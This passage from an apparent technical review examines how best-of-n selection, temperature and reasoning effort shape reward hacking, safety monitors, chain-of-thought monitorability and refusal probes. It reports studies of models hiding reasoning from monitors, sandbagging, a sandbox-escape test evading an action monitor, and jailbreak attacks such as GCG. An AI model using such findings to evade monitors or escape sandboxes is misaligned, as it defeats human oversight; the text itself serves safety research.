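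HedgeTune, the remedy from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for that peak. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, which an operator might get once from a more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates the true reward r(u) at each rank, and finds the n at which the slope of the average true reward is zero:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The method can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n.

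In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies of 44 million parameters to imitate a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and tuning found the peak. In others the proxy was misleading throughout, and it was best not to select by proxy score. These results show that reward hacking can happen, but because the proxies were so small and noisy, they are weak evidence of how common it is with full-sized reward models.

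### Checking the top of the score range

Gui and colleagues measured how often the answers that a reward model scores highest are less accurate than a random pick. They used public data with 32 answers per prompt, scores from 13 reward models and automatic checks of correctness on five tasks, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination they computed the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers minus the average accuracy of all 32. A negative value means that the top four are worse than a random pick.

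Six of the 65 combinations had a negative tail excess, all on the programming task MBPP+. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. Three others made accuracy worse from the second sample on, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 samples. One of these has 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

The measure can also be used to limit the number of samples, n. Gui and colleagues chose a cap on one half of the data and tested it on the other. Negative tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 for predicting where a cap would help. Ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. Only nine of the 130 test cases benefited from a cap. Across the six bad combinations, capping raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 samples.

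Their theory explains why some scoring errors are worse than others. Suppose true quality is bounded and the scorer's random error doesn't depend on it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, drawing more samples keeps helping. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, a very high score eventually is no longer evidence of quality, and the highest-scoring answer is no better than a random one. If the errors instead depend on quality and are largest for bad answers, the highest-scoring answer can be worse than a random one.

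If a scorer misjudges only the top 0.1% of answers, the effect on the best of 16 samples is at most 1.6% of the range of true quality, but with 1,000 samples it can reach 63%. An evaluation with few samples can therefore miss a defect that determines most answers in a deployment with many, so a test with 32 samples cannot establish that a deployment with 1,000 is reliable.

The scorer's input format also matters. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 64 samples when a reward model called Tulu was given both question and answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four samples and had fallen six points by 256. Putting a neutral placeholder where the question would go in the usual chat layout removed most of the drop, so the change in layout may have done more harm than the missing question.

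### Pessimistic selection

Capping n throws away some of the benefit of extra samples. The alternative is to keep sampling but distrust unusual answers, for which the reward model's score is least reliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this in three steps:

1. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations.
2. For each new candidate, they measure the network's prediction error, which tends to be larger for answers unlike the training examples.
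3. They subtract a multiple of that error from the reward and return the answer with the highest result.

They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B and up to 512 samples. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar material. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Reward alone, best n | Reward alone, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 | Reward and penalty, n = 512 |
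|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. The paper describes steady improvement up to 512 samples, but its table shows the combined method falling from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1%. On the two harder benchmarks, adding this reward model to the penalty made results worse. Part of the penalty's gain may come from formatting. In the paper's example, the wrong answer that the reward model scored highly also ignored the required format, and a preference for typical answers favours ones that the grader can parse.

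Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they tested it only on reasoning tasks. A penalty on unusual answers would help if harmful answers are unusual for the model. It would do little against a flaw that appears in otherwise typical answers, and it could favour harmful answers when the model usually complies with a harmful request.

Pessimism can also make selection worse when the scorer is good. Wachi and colleagues tried a rule that limits how far selection can move from the answers that pass the filter. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, but with Skywork it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal under mild conditions for winning pairwise comparisons. Developers usually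 judge reward models by such comparisons, but a high win rate doesn't rule out a rare and serious failure.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets the degree of pessimism separately for each prompt by estimating how the scores thin out near the maximum. The method is less pessimistic when high scores are rare and more pessimistic when many answers score near the maximum. It needs no labelled answers, so it is easier to use than HedgeTune or tail excess. However, the scores alone may not carry enough information. Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a cap would help, and their AUC was 0.355, worse than guessing. They did not test Best-of-Tails itself.

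### What selection does to a monitor's error rates

A monitor placed after the selection step reads only the selected answer. If 15 of 16 candidates were harmful and the scorer picked the harmless one, the monitor's input would not show how close the system came to returning a harmful answer. A monitor that reads all 16 could estimate the model's elicitation probability for that prompt.

If the monitor reads every candidate and any one of them can set off the alarm, false alarms become more frequent. With a false alarm rate of 1% per answer and independent errors, 16 harmless candidates trigger an alarm 15% of the time. To bring that back to 1%, the operator would have to cut the rate per answer to about 0.06%, and with that stricter threshold the monitor would miss more real failures. Many of the alarms would also concern text that no user receives, as with rejected draft tokens.

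The false alarm rate can also move away from 1% when the monitor reads only the winner, because the operator set the threshold on ordinary answers. If the harmless answers that trigger the monitor are long and detailed, and the reward model ranks them highest, the monitor would flag up to 15% of harmless winners, or almost none if the reward model ranks them lowest. The share of real failures that the monitor catches can shift in the same way, so an operator needs to set the threshold on winners chosen with the same reward model and the same n as in deployment.

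Best-of-n selection can let more failures through even when the monitor's error rates stay the same. For example, the scorer that always prefers flawed answers could be paired with a monitor that catches 90% of flaws regardless of score. Without selection, 0.5% of replies are flawed and get past the monitor. With best-of-16 followed by the monitor, this rises to 5.6%, and the monitor blocks half of all replies. If the monitor instead filters the candidates before selection, users nearly always get a reply, but 7.7% of replies are flawed, because the scorer picks a flawed answer whenever the monitor misses at least one among the 16.

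**Log-probabilities.** The winner's log-probability measures how likely the model was to write that answer in a single sample, which differs from how likely the system was to return it. If the flawed answers in the example all had the same text, that text would have a probability of 0.05 and an uncertainty score of 3.00, but the system would return it 56% of the time, which corresponds to a score of 0.58. A monitor that used the raw value to estimate how often users see the answer would underestimate it by a factor of 11. Correcting the value requires knowing where the answer ranks among ordinary samples. Its rank in the current batch doesn't help because the winner always ranks first.

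Some systems sample several answers, choose the one with the highest score, and treat that score as the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are wrong, and the scorer gives 2% of wrong answers a score above 0.9. The chosen answer will then score above 0.9 about 28% of the time. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that reward models learn only which of two answers is better, so they can pick the least bad of many unacceptable ones. Their reward model also learns whether an answer is good enough, and their program samples in small batches until it finds one that is. When tuned for safety rather than speed, this method picked unacceptable answers 70% less often.

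Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a scorer that rates each answer using information from all the others. They tested its confidence on the answers selected by best-of-64 on competition mathematics problems and found that it matched actual accuracy well. Testing the selected answers is the right check for a system that selects, because a score can be accurate on average over all candidates and still be too high for the selected ones.

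A related rule is to keep sampling until an answer passes a verifier, such as a set of unit tests for a program. Each extra attempt on a hard problem is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) used the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B on a programming benchmark to calculate that the best number of attempts was at most three, even if computation cost nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) measures the verifier's errors, then uses them to choose the number of samples and the threshold together.

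### When the monitor does the selecting

An operator can also use a safety classifier as the scorer, which can make replies safer. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B by forcing each reply to start with ten tokens of a harmful answer. Best-of-n with the small classifier Llama Guard 3 1B as scorer reduced the attack's success rate to about 50%. With a similar amount of computation, beam search and tree search guided by the same classifier left the rate at about 70% and 80%, respectively, because they used much of that computation to run the classifier.

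Once a classifier has been used to select a reply, its score is no longer independent evidence that the reply is safe. Suppose a jailbreak makes every answer harmful, and the classifier wrongly passes 10% of them. It raises an alarm on 90% of replies without selection, but on only 19% with best-of-16, because it must then flag all 16 candidates to raise an alarm. An operator watching the alarm rate would see what looks like a large improvement, although the replies are as harmful as before.

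A second classifier not used for selection can provide the missing check, as the HarmBench classifier did for Wachi and colleagues. How much it helps depends on whether the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both miss the same 10% of harmful answers, the second classifier will also pass 81% of the harmful replies in this example.

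## Monitors that read reasoning, replies and activations

A classifier that reads only the finished reply can't check how the model arrived at it, so some monitors read the reasoning the model writes before it replies, and others read its activations. These monitors don't compute an uncertainty score, but decoding settings still affect most of what they read. A monitor that is a language model also has its own decoding settings.

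### Scoring a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict chosen properties of a model's behaviour. The property can be a kind of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task, or something harmless, such as relying on a hint. OpenAI's main metric is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses:

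g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases the monitor flags among those that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share it does not flag among those that lack it.

Suppose a model cheats in 5% of runs. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, but its g-mean² is zero. Flagging runs at random gives at most 0.25. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.72. The metric does not depend on how common cheating is, so a monitor with a good score can still be unusable. If only one run in 1,000 involves cheating, the monitor that scored 0.72 raises about 125 false alarms for every case it catches.

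A monitorability score depends on the monitor as well as the model. The main scores in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* come from one monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although the paper treats monitorability as a property of the evaluated model alone. A more capable monitor might find more in the same reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitoring can fail because the reasoning leaves out relevant information or because the monitor can't follow it. They add that the reasoning can omit what the monitor already knows. For example, a model multiplying long numbers doesn't need to write that 2 × 2 = 4.

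*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a different measure, which needs no examples of misbehaviour. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer (coverage). Several frontier models of the time scored highly on this measure when tested on difficult benchmarks. Emmons and colleagues recommend using it to supplement, not replace, tests with models that try to evade the monitor.

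### What the tests hold fixed and what they sample

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, the monitor has to predict an outcome that a program can check, such as whether a model cheated on a coding problem. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the one the model followed. The rest are intervention tests, which make a controlled change, such as adding a hint that points to a particular answer, and measure whether the monitor can find the change's influence in the reasoning.

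Intervention tests depend directly on sampling. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If p₁ is the share of runs that give the hinted answer with the hint, and p₀ the share without it, the estimated effect of the hint is

TE = p₁ − p₀

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 12 of 30 runs with the hint and 6 of 30 without it. The effect is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so about half of the 12 answers are due to the hint, and the monitor has no hint use to find in the other half. The metric accounts for this through the ratio TE/p₁ and leaves out problems where the effect isn't positive.

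The temperature of the tested model can therefore change the score before the monitor reads anything. Suppose the answer is a single token with one alternative, and at T = 1 the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.4 with the hint and 0.2 without it. At T = 0.5 these probabilities fall to 0.31 and 0.06, and the fraction of hinted answers due to the hint rises from a half to about four fifths. Under greedy decoding, the model never gives the hinted answer, so the test excludes the problem. A reasoning model can reach an answer by many paths, so the real changes would be less regular.

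Chance can also make an effect appear where none exists. If both true shares are 0.2, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.10, and more than 40% of such problems will show a positive effect. The score then penalizes the monitor for missing an effect that doesn't exist. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs on each side to check that the effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and compute the score from the other 12. About 2.5% of problems with no real effect should pass that check. Using separate runs also avoids a winner's curse like the one in best-of-n, because luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

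The correction overturned one of OpenAI's earlier results. In a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, which is too few to report a score. The apparent fall came from sampling noise. Anyone who compares monitorability at two temperatures could also mistake noise for a real change, because temperature changes both the size of the effects and the noise around them.

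### Reasoning effort

OpenAI's published comparisons vary how long a model reasons, how it was trained and how large it is, so they don't show what changing the temperature would do. Reasoning effort is an inference setting, since an operator can change it without retraining, but it isn't a sampling rule like temperature, because it changes the probabilities the model computes rather than how the program draws from them. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes effort levels as modes that a model learns, and counts five or six for each model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

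In the 2025 tests, models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that read only actions and final replies. Most of the frontier models were fairly monitorable, but monitorability scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Longer reasoning gives the monitor more text in which a relevant step might appear. It may also be harder for the model to control. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning fell quickly as they reasoned for longer. Both are plausible reasons for the pattern, and the tests don't separate them.

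OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that varied by up to a factor of 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several effort levels and compared models at equal capability. A small model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor.

OpenAI calls the drawback of this choice a monitorability tax. The small model needs more computation to reach the same capability. If the operator would otherwise have spent that computation on more effort from the large model, choosing the small one gives slightly lower capability in return for higher monitorability. As a rough illustration, if computation per token is proportional to model size, a model one tenth as large that writes 20 times as many tokens uses twice the computation. The user may also wait longer,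 a delay that OpenAI did not include in the tax.

OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern. The capability tests covered the same fields as the training, so the trade-off may differ in other fields.

After the model replies, an operator can ask a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, and have the monitor read the new reasoning. This improved monitorability on average across four OpenAI models, especially at low effort, and asking repeatedly helped further. The gain was smaller when the monitor could read only the follow-up answers. To use computation more selectively, an operator can ask follow-ups only in suspicious cases instead of using long reasoning every time, though OpenAI describes the results as preliminary.

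### What newer models can do without writing it down

The 2025 results come from GPT-5 and earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two indirect signs of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Both abilities would make the reasoning a less dependable record. OpenAI calls these signs imperfect but concludes from them that more capable models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

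Pretraining strongly influences the first sign. Models solved more without written reasoning when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted ordinary text better. Some architecture changes also helped models do this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Pretraining aims to improve text prediction, so developers can't easily sacrifice better prediction to avoid the problem.

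The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. In 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce monitorability in two frontier training runs. In March 2026, it found that control over reasoning fell with more post-training. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase that control. These results can all be true, because the training differed and control is only one part of monitorability, but they rule out assuming that more reinforcement learning is harmless.

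The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar overall conclusion from its pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

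According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Higher effort may therefore help a monitor less than it used to, because a model that can do a task without writing out its working may produce a long text that omits the step the monitor needs. On harder tasks, the model still has to write its working down.

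AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words, which fits OpenAI's finding about longer reasoning. The test used explicit instructions and did not estimate how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

Monitoring actions alone has also become less reliable. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

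These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. The pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 tested had its safeguards off but still refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of all runs. If a different temperature changed how often the model refused, that 16% figure could change even if the monitor performed equally well.

### Probes before and during the reply

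Decoding settings can't affect a probe that reads only the last prompt token. Howard and colleagues trained such a probe on the activations in one layer of each of seven models. The probes predicted whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996.

A greedy reply is easier to predict than a sampled one because each prompt has only one. The preservation rates from the same experiments imply that, for prompts whose greedy reply is a refusal, even a probe that predicts greedy replies perfectly would wrongly predict a refusal for about 3% of sampled replies at T = 1 and about 8% at T = 2.

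What a probe predicts also depends on its training labels. Howard and colleagues compared their method with a probe that reads activations at the same token but detects harmful prompts instead of upcoming refusals. On JailbreakBench, this harmfulness probe flagged 61% to 77% of the prompts that the models did not refuse. That may be acceptable for filtering risky topics, but it makes the probe a poor predictor of the model's behavior. The refusal probe, combined with refusal-gated decoding's text check, wrongly held back at most about 2% of non-refused prompts in any test set.

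The probe can detect a refusal before its wording is determined. Howard and colleagues examined this in Qwen2.5-7B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to its intermediate layers to see which token each would predict. The word "sorry" became the top prediction only at layer 22 or 23 of 28.

Temperature affects a probe only by changing the text of the reply. The network doesn't take temperature as an input, so it computes the same activations for the same text, apart from rounding differences, whatever temperature was used to generate it. An operator can therefore test a probe on saved replies from the deployment, without generating new ones.

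Howard and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. Features associated with refusal were active less often in the first few reply tokens at T = 2 than at T = 1. Control features that were normally active about as often as the refusal features did not change, so the higher temperature had not weakened features in general.

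Part of the drop comes from changes in wording. Among prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, 43% of samples at T = 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer began with a known refusal phrase. The others refused in different words, and a refusal feature in the later layers was active about half as often for them. A monitor that treated this feature as a sign of refusal would miss some real refusals at T = 2, much as a monitor that matches stock phrases does. The finding covers one model and 100 pairs of harmful and benign requests, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and requests.

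Reasoning effort can affect a probe too, because longer outputs give it more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a probe wrongly raises an alarm at one harmless token in 10,000, and a single alarm flags the whole output. If the errors were independent, the probe would flag about 10% of harmless outputs with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. The real increase would probably be smaller, because readings at neighbouring tokens tend to be similar. Still, an operator who raises the effort may need to reset the threshold, and the extra false alarms could cancel some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

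### When the monitor is also sampled

Monitors of reasoning and replies are often language models, and they can give different verdicts on the same text when their answers are sampled. For example, a monitor might answer with one token, "flag" or "clear". At temperature T = 1, its probability of answering "flag" is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three harmful outputs, and 0.2 and 0.05 for two harmless ones. The table shows how the monitor's average performance changes with its own temperature.

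| Monitor's temperature | True positive rate | True negative rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| T = 2 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

The monitored model and its five outputs are the same in every row. An evaluator who overlooked the monitor's temperature could conclude that one model was much easier to monitor than another, even though only the monitor's settings differed.

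Greedy decoding does best in this example because the monitor's more likely verdict is correct for four of the five outputs. But it will never catch the harmful output that has a 0.3 probability of being flagged at T = 1, however often the operator repeats the check. Ten samples at T = 1 would flag that output at least once 97% of the time, but would also flag the harmless output that has a 0.2 probability of being flagged at least once 89% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of several samples moves the result towards the greedy verdict, so it makes the monitor more consistent but doesn't correct it where the wrong verdict is more likely.

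An operator with access to log-probabilities can avoid sampling the verdict by reading the probability of "flag" and choosing a threshold. In this example, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 separates all the harmful outputs from the harmless ones, for a g-mean² of 1. Real outputs are rarely so easy to separate, but the probability still provides more information than a single verdict. If the monitor reasons before its verdict, the final probability also depends on the sampled reasoning, so the operator would have to average over several runs.

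Larsen's judge, which sampled at a temperature of 1, gave different labels to some identical replies. Greedy decoding would make such a judge more consistent, but rounding can still change a verdict, and some services don't offer greedy decoding.

Sampling noise matters less for an average over many outputs than for a decision about one. If a monitor flags a dangerous action 90% of the time and the system submits that action ten times, there is a 65% chance that at least one submission gets through. Saving the first verdict and reusing it prevents this, but only if the input is identical each time.

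A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. When the panel that Howard and colleagues used disagreed with people, it always marked a refusal where they did not. Its members therefore probably share some errors that repeated runs would not remove.

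The monitor's own reasoning effort also matters. When OpenAI had various monitors judge the same GPT-5 model in the 2025 tests, larger monitors generally did better, as did reasoning models at higher effort. In a separate comparison where the monitors judged o4-mini, they improved faster with extra effort when they could read o4-mini's reasoning than when they could read only its actions and answers.

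## Whether a safety evaluation carries over to other decoding settings

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and a judge model finds harmful replies to 20 of them. The developer reports a failure rate of 2%. It then deploys the model at T = 1, behind a monitor whose threshold it chose using greedy replies. A customer who expects the 2% figure to hold is relying on five premises:

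1. The provider serves the same model that the developer tested.
2. The new settings leave the output distribution unchanged, or change it in a known way.
3. The reported measure is insensitive to any change that remains.
4. The monitor's threshold still gives the same error rates.
5. The customer knows the decoding settings on both sides.

Some claims that a result carries over need fewer assumptions. If two decoding settings produce exactly the same output distribution, every measure of the final replies is also the same, and a monitor that reads only those replies keeps its error rates. A claim about the model alone doesn't depend on a monitor's threshold. A customer who doesn't know the settings can't judge whether the 2% figure still applies, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

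### The model that users reach

A model's behaviour depends on the software around it as well as its weights. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, attacked Llama 3.1 8B with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful prompt. The attack succeeded on 77% of prompts with Meta's chat template, the layout that marks where each speaker's turn begins, and on 85% with the default template in the Transformers library. It succeeded on 71% with an 8-bit copy of the model and on 47% without a system message. A researcher could reasonably have chosen any of these setups, and a paper would describe them all as the same test.

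Users can rarely confirm that such details match. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 ICML paper, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosts). It looked for a versioned identifier of the tested model, an identifier of the served version visible through the API, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation. No provider supplied all three. Four small probes found differences in behaviour, including between services offering DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated deterministic requests. The paper couldn't attribute these differences to a particular cause without a public link to a tested version.

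*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers and seven hosting companies. Seven of the developers publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the API is the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which dated version it tested. Anthropic came closest, stating in its Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released version. However, some of the card's dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so they are cautious estimates of what the model can do rather than measurements of the served system.

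Two evaluations run at the same temperature may still test different models, even if they request the same model name. The API name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months, so a script that requested it at temperature zero could have tested different models on different days. Setups also vary between hosting companies. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't, and only one of the seven hosts publishes the number format it uses for each model.

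One person scored the companies, although a co-author checked the evidence. The two audits also probably cover many of the same companies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a company without public evidence may still have internal records. The developer in the example can satisfy this premise for itself by recording the exact version, system prompt and filters, but its customers usually have to trust that it did. They could avoid this if more companies followed Replicate, a host that identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the served files are identical to the tested ones.

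According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline some requests, and developers can have most of these rerun automatically on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who leaves this option off would record a refusal where an application that uses it might return another model's answer.

### The output distribution

Exact speculative decoding leaves the distribution unchanged in theory, so a result should carry over apart from rounding and software errors. A change of temperature alters the distribution, but sometimes in a way that the developer can calculate. If it sampled replies at one temperature and saved the full logits at every step, it can estimate the failure rate at another by giving each reply y the weight

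P_new(y) / P_old(y)

This is the same correction that Angell and colleagues used to estimate rare failures. It works well for short replies and badly for long ones. Suppose each of 100 steps has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1. The reply that takes the likelier token every time makes up 29% of replies at T = 0.5, but sampling at T = 1 produces it about once in 38,000 draws. When it does appear, it gets a weight of about 11,000. A test with a few thousand samples at T = 1 would probably miss the most common reply in a deployment at T = 0.5.

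Greedy results can't be reweighted, because greedy decoding gives one reply a probability of one and every other reply zero. The test therefore contains no examples of anything else the model might write at T = 1. In the 100-step example, the tested reply would make up about 0.003% of replies in deployment. The other replies may well behave the same way, since many of them differ only in wording, but the greedy test can't show whether they do.

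### The reported measure

A result can still hold after the distribution changes if the change doesn't affect the measure. Larsen and others found that average compliance often changes little between greedy decoding and T = 1, so the reported 2% may be roughly right for the deployment. Claims about repeated attempts can still be wrong. If each of the 1,000 prompts had a 2% chance of producing a harmful reply at T = 1, 50 attempts at each would produce at least one harmful reply for about 640 prompts, compared with 20 under greedy decoding.

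Comparisons between published results also depend on the number of attempts. Beyer and colleagues distinguish attacks that query the model repeatedly until one reply is harmful from attacks that prepare one prompt and test it once with greedy decoding. Papers report an attack success rate for both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists prompts, judges, reporting rules and the number of attempts among the ways public safety tests differ. It therefore recommends comparing models on individual indicators, with the details of each test attached.

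The measured unsafe rate also depends on the judge. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested nine models with one greedy reply per prompt. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the replies, all three commercial systems had lower unsafe rates than every open model. On SORRY-Bench, however, which used its own judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was rated as fulfilling 13.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 17.0–23.2% for the commercial systems. The two judges follow different labelling rules. An evaluator who changed both the judge and the temperature between tests could easily mistake one effect for the other.

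### The monitor's threshold

A monitor that reads only the prompt flags the same prompts under any decoding settings, but one that reads replies may need a new threshold when the settings change.

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless replies follow a normal distribution, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless greedy replies exceed it. Harmful replies score three standard deviations higher on average, so the monitor catches 75% of them. If sampling at T = 1 raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the monitor catches 88% of harmful replies, but its false alarm rate rises to 3.4%, which on a million harmless replies a day means 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. If sampling lowered the scores by the same amount, the monitor would catch only 57% of harmful replies, but an operator watching the alarm count might think it had improved because it would raise fewer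 false alarms.

### What developers disclose and allow

Users of the main developers' recent models often can't choose the sampling settings. The table summarises OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's migration guide and release notes, Google's guide to the Gemini API, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

| Models | Can users choose the temperature? | Documented treatment of the setting |
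|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI tells developers to remove it |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI tells developers to remove it if reasoning is on |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Some values cause an error |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | Any non-default value causes an error |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash | No | The service ignores it |

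The same restrictions apply to top-p. OpenAI also tells developers not to request log-probabilities when reasoning is on, so a monitor that needs log-probabilities can't run on GPT-6 Astra through the public API.

Some services ignore sampling settings without returning an error, so an evaluator may not realize that the settings had no effect. OpenRouter does this with temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5. Google currently does the same for its recent models, although it plans to return an error for future ones. On either service, a test script that requests temperature zero will get sampled replies. Google suggests using explicit system instructions to make replies more consistent, and Google Cloud suggests adjusting the reasoning level. Both change the probabilities the model computes, so neither is a substitute for greedy decoding.

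Because of these restrictions, outside evaluators and paying customers who use the same API probably get the same sampling rule, even if neither knows exactly what it is. They can still differ in reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a script that doesn't specify the effort will test the two models at different levels. Reasoning also counts towards the limit on output length. With a low limit, Fable 5.2 can run out of tokens before it writes any reply, and a classifier might count the empty output as safe.

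Chat products are harder to check. Seven developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

Much less is known about the sampling settings behind developers' own safety reports. Abraham and Bucknall's 29 questions cover whether an API offers deterministic sampling or a random seed, but not whether a system card states the temperature or the number of attempts per prompt. No published audit appears to have counted how many cards state these settings. A customer who sees only a 2% failure rate can't tell whether the developer used greedy decoding, sampled once per prompt or took the worst of many samples.

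### The case for greedy tests

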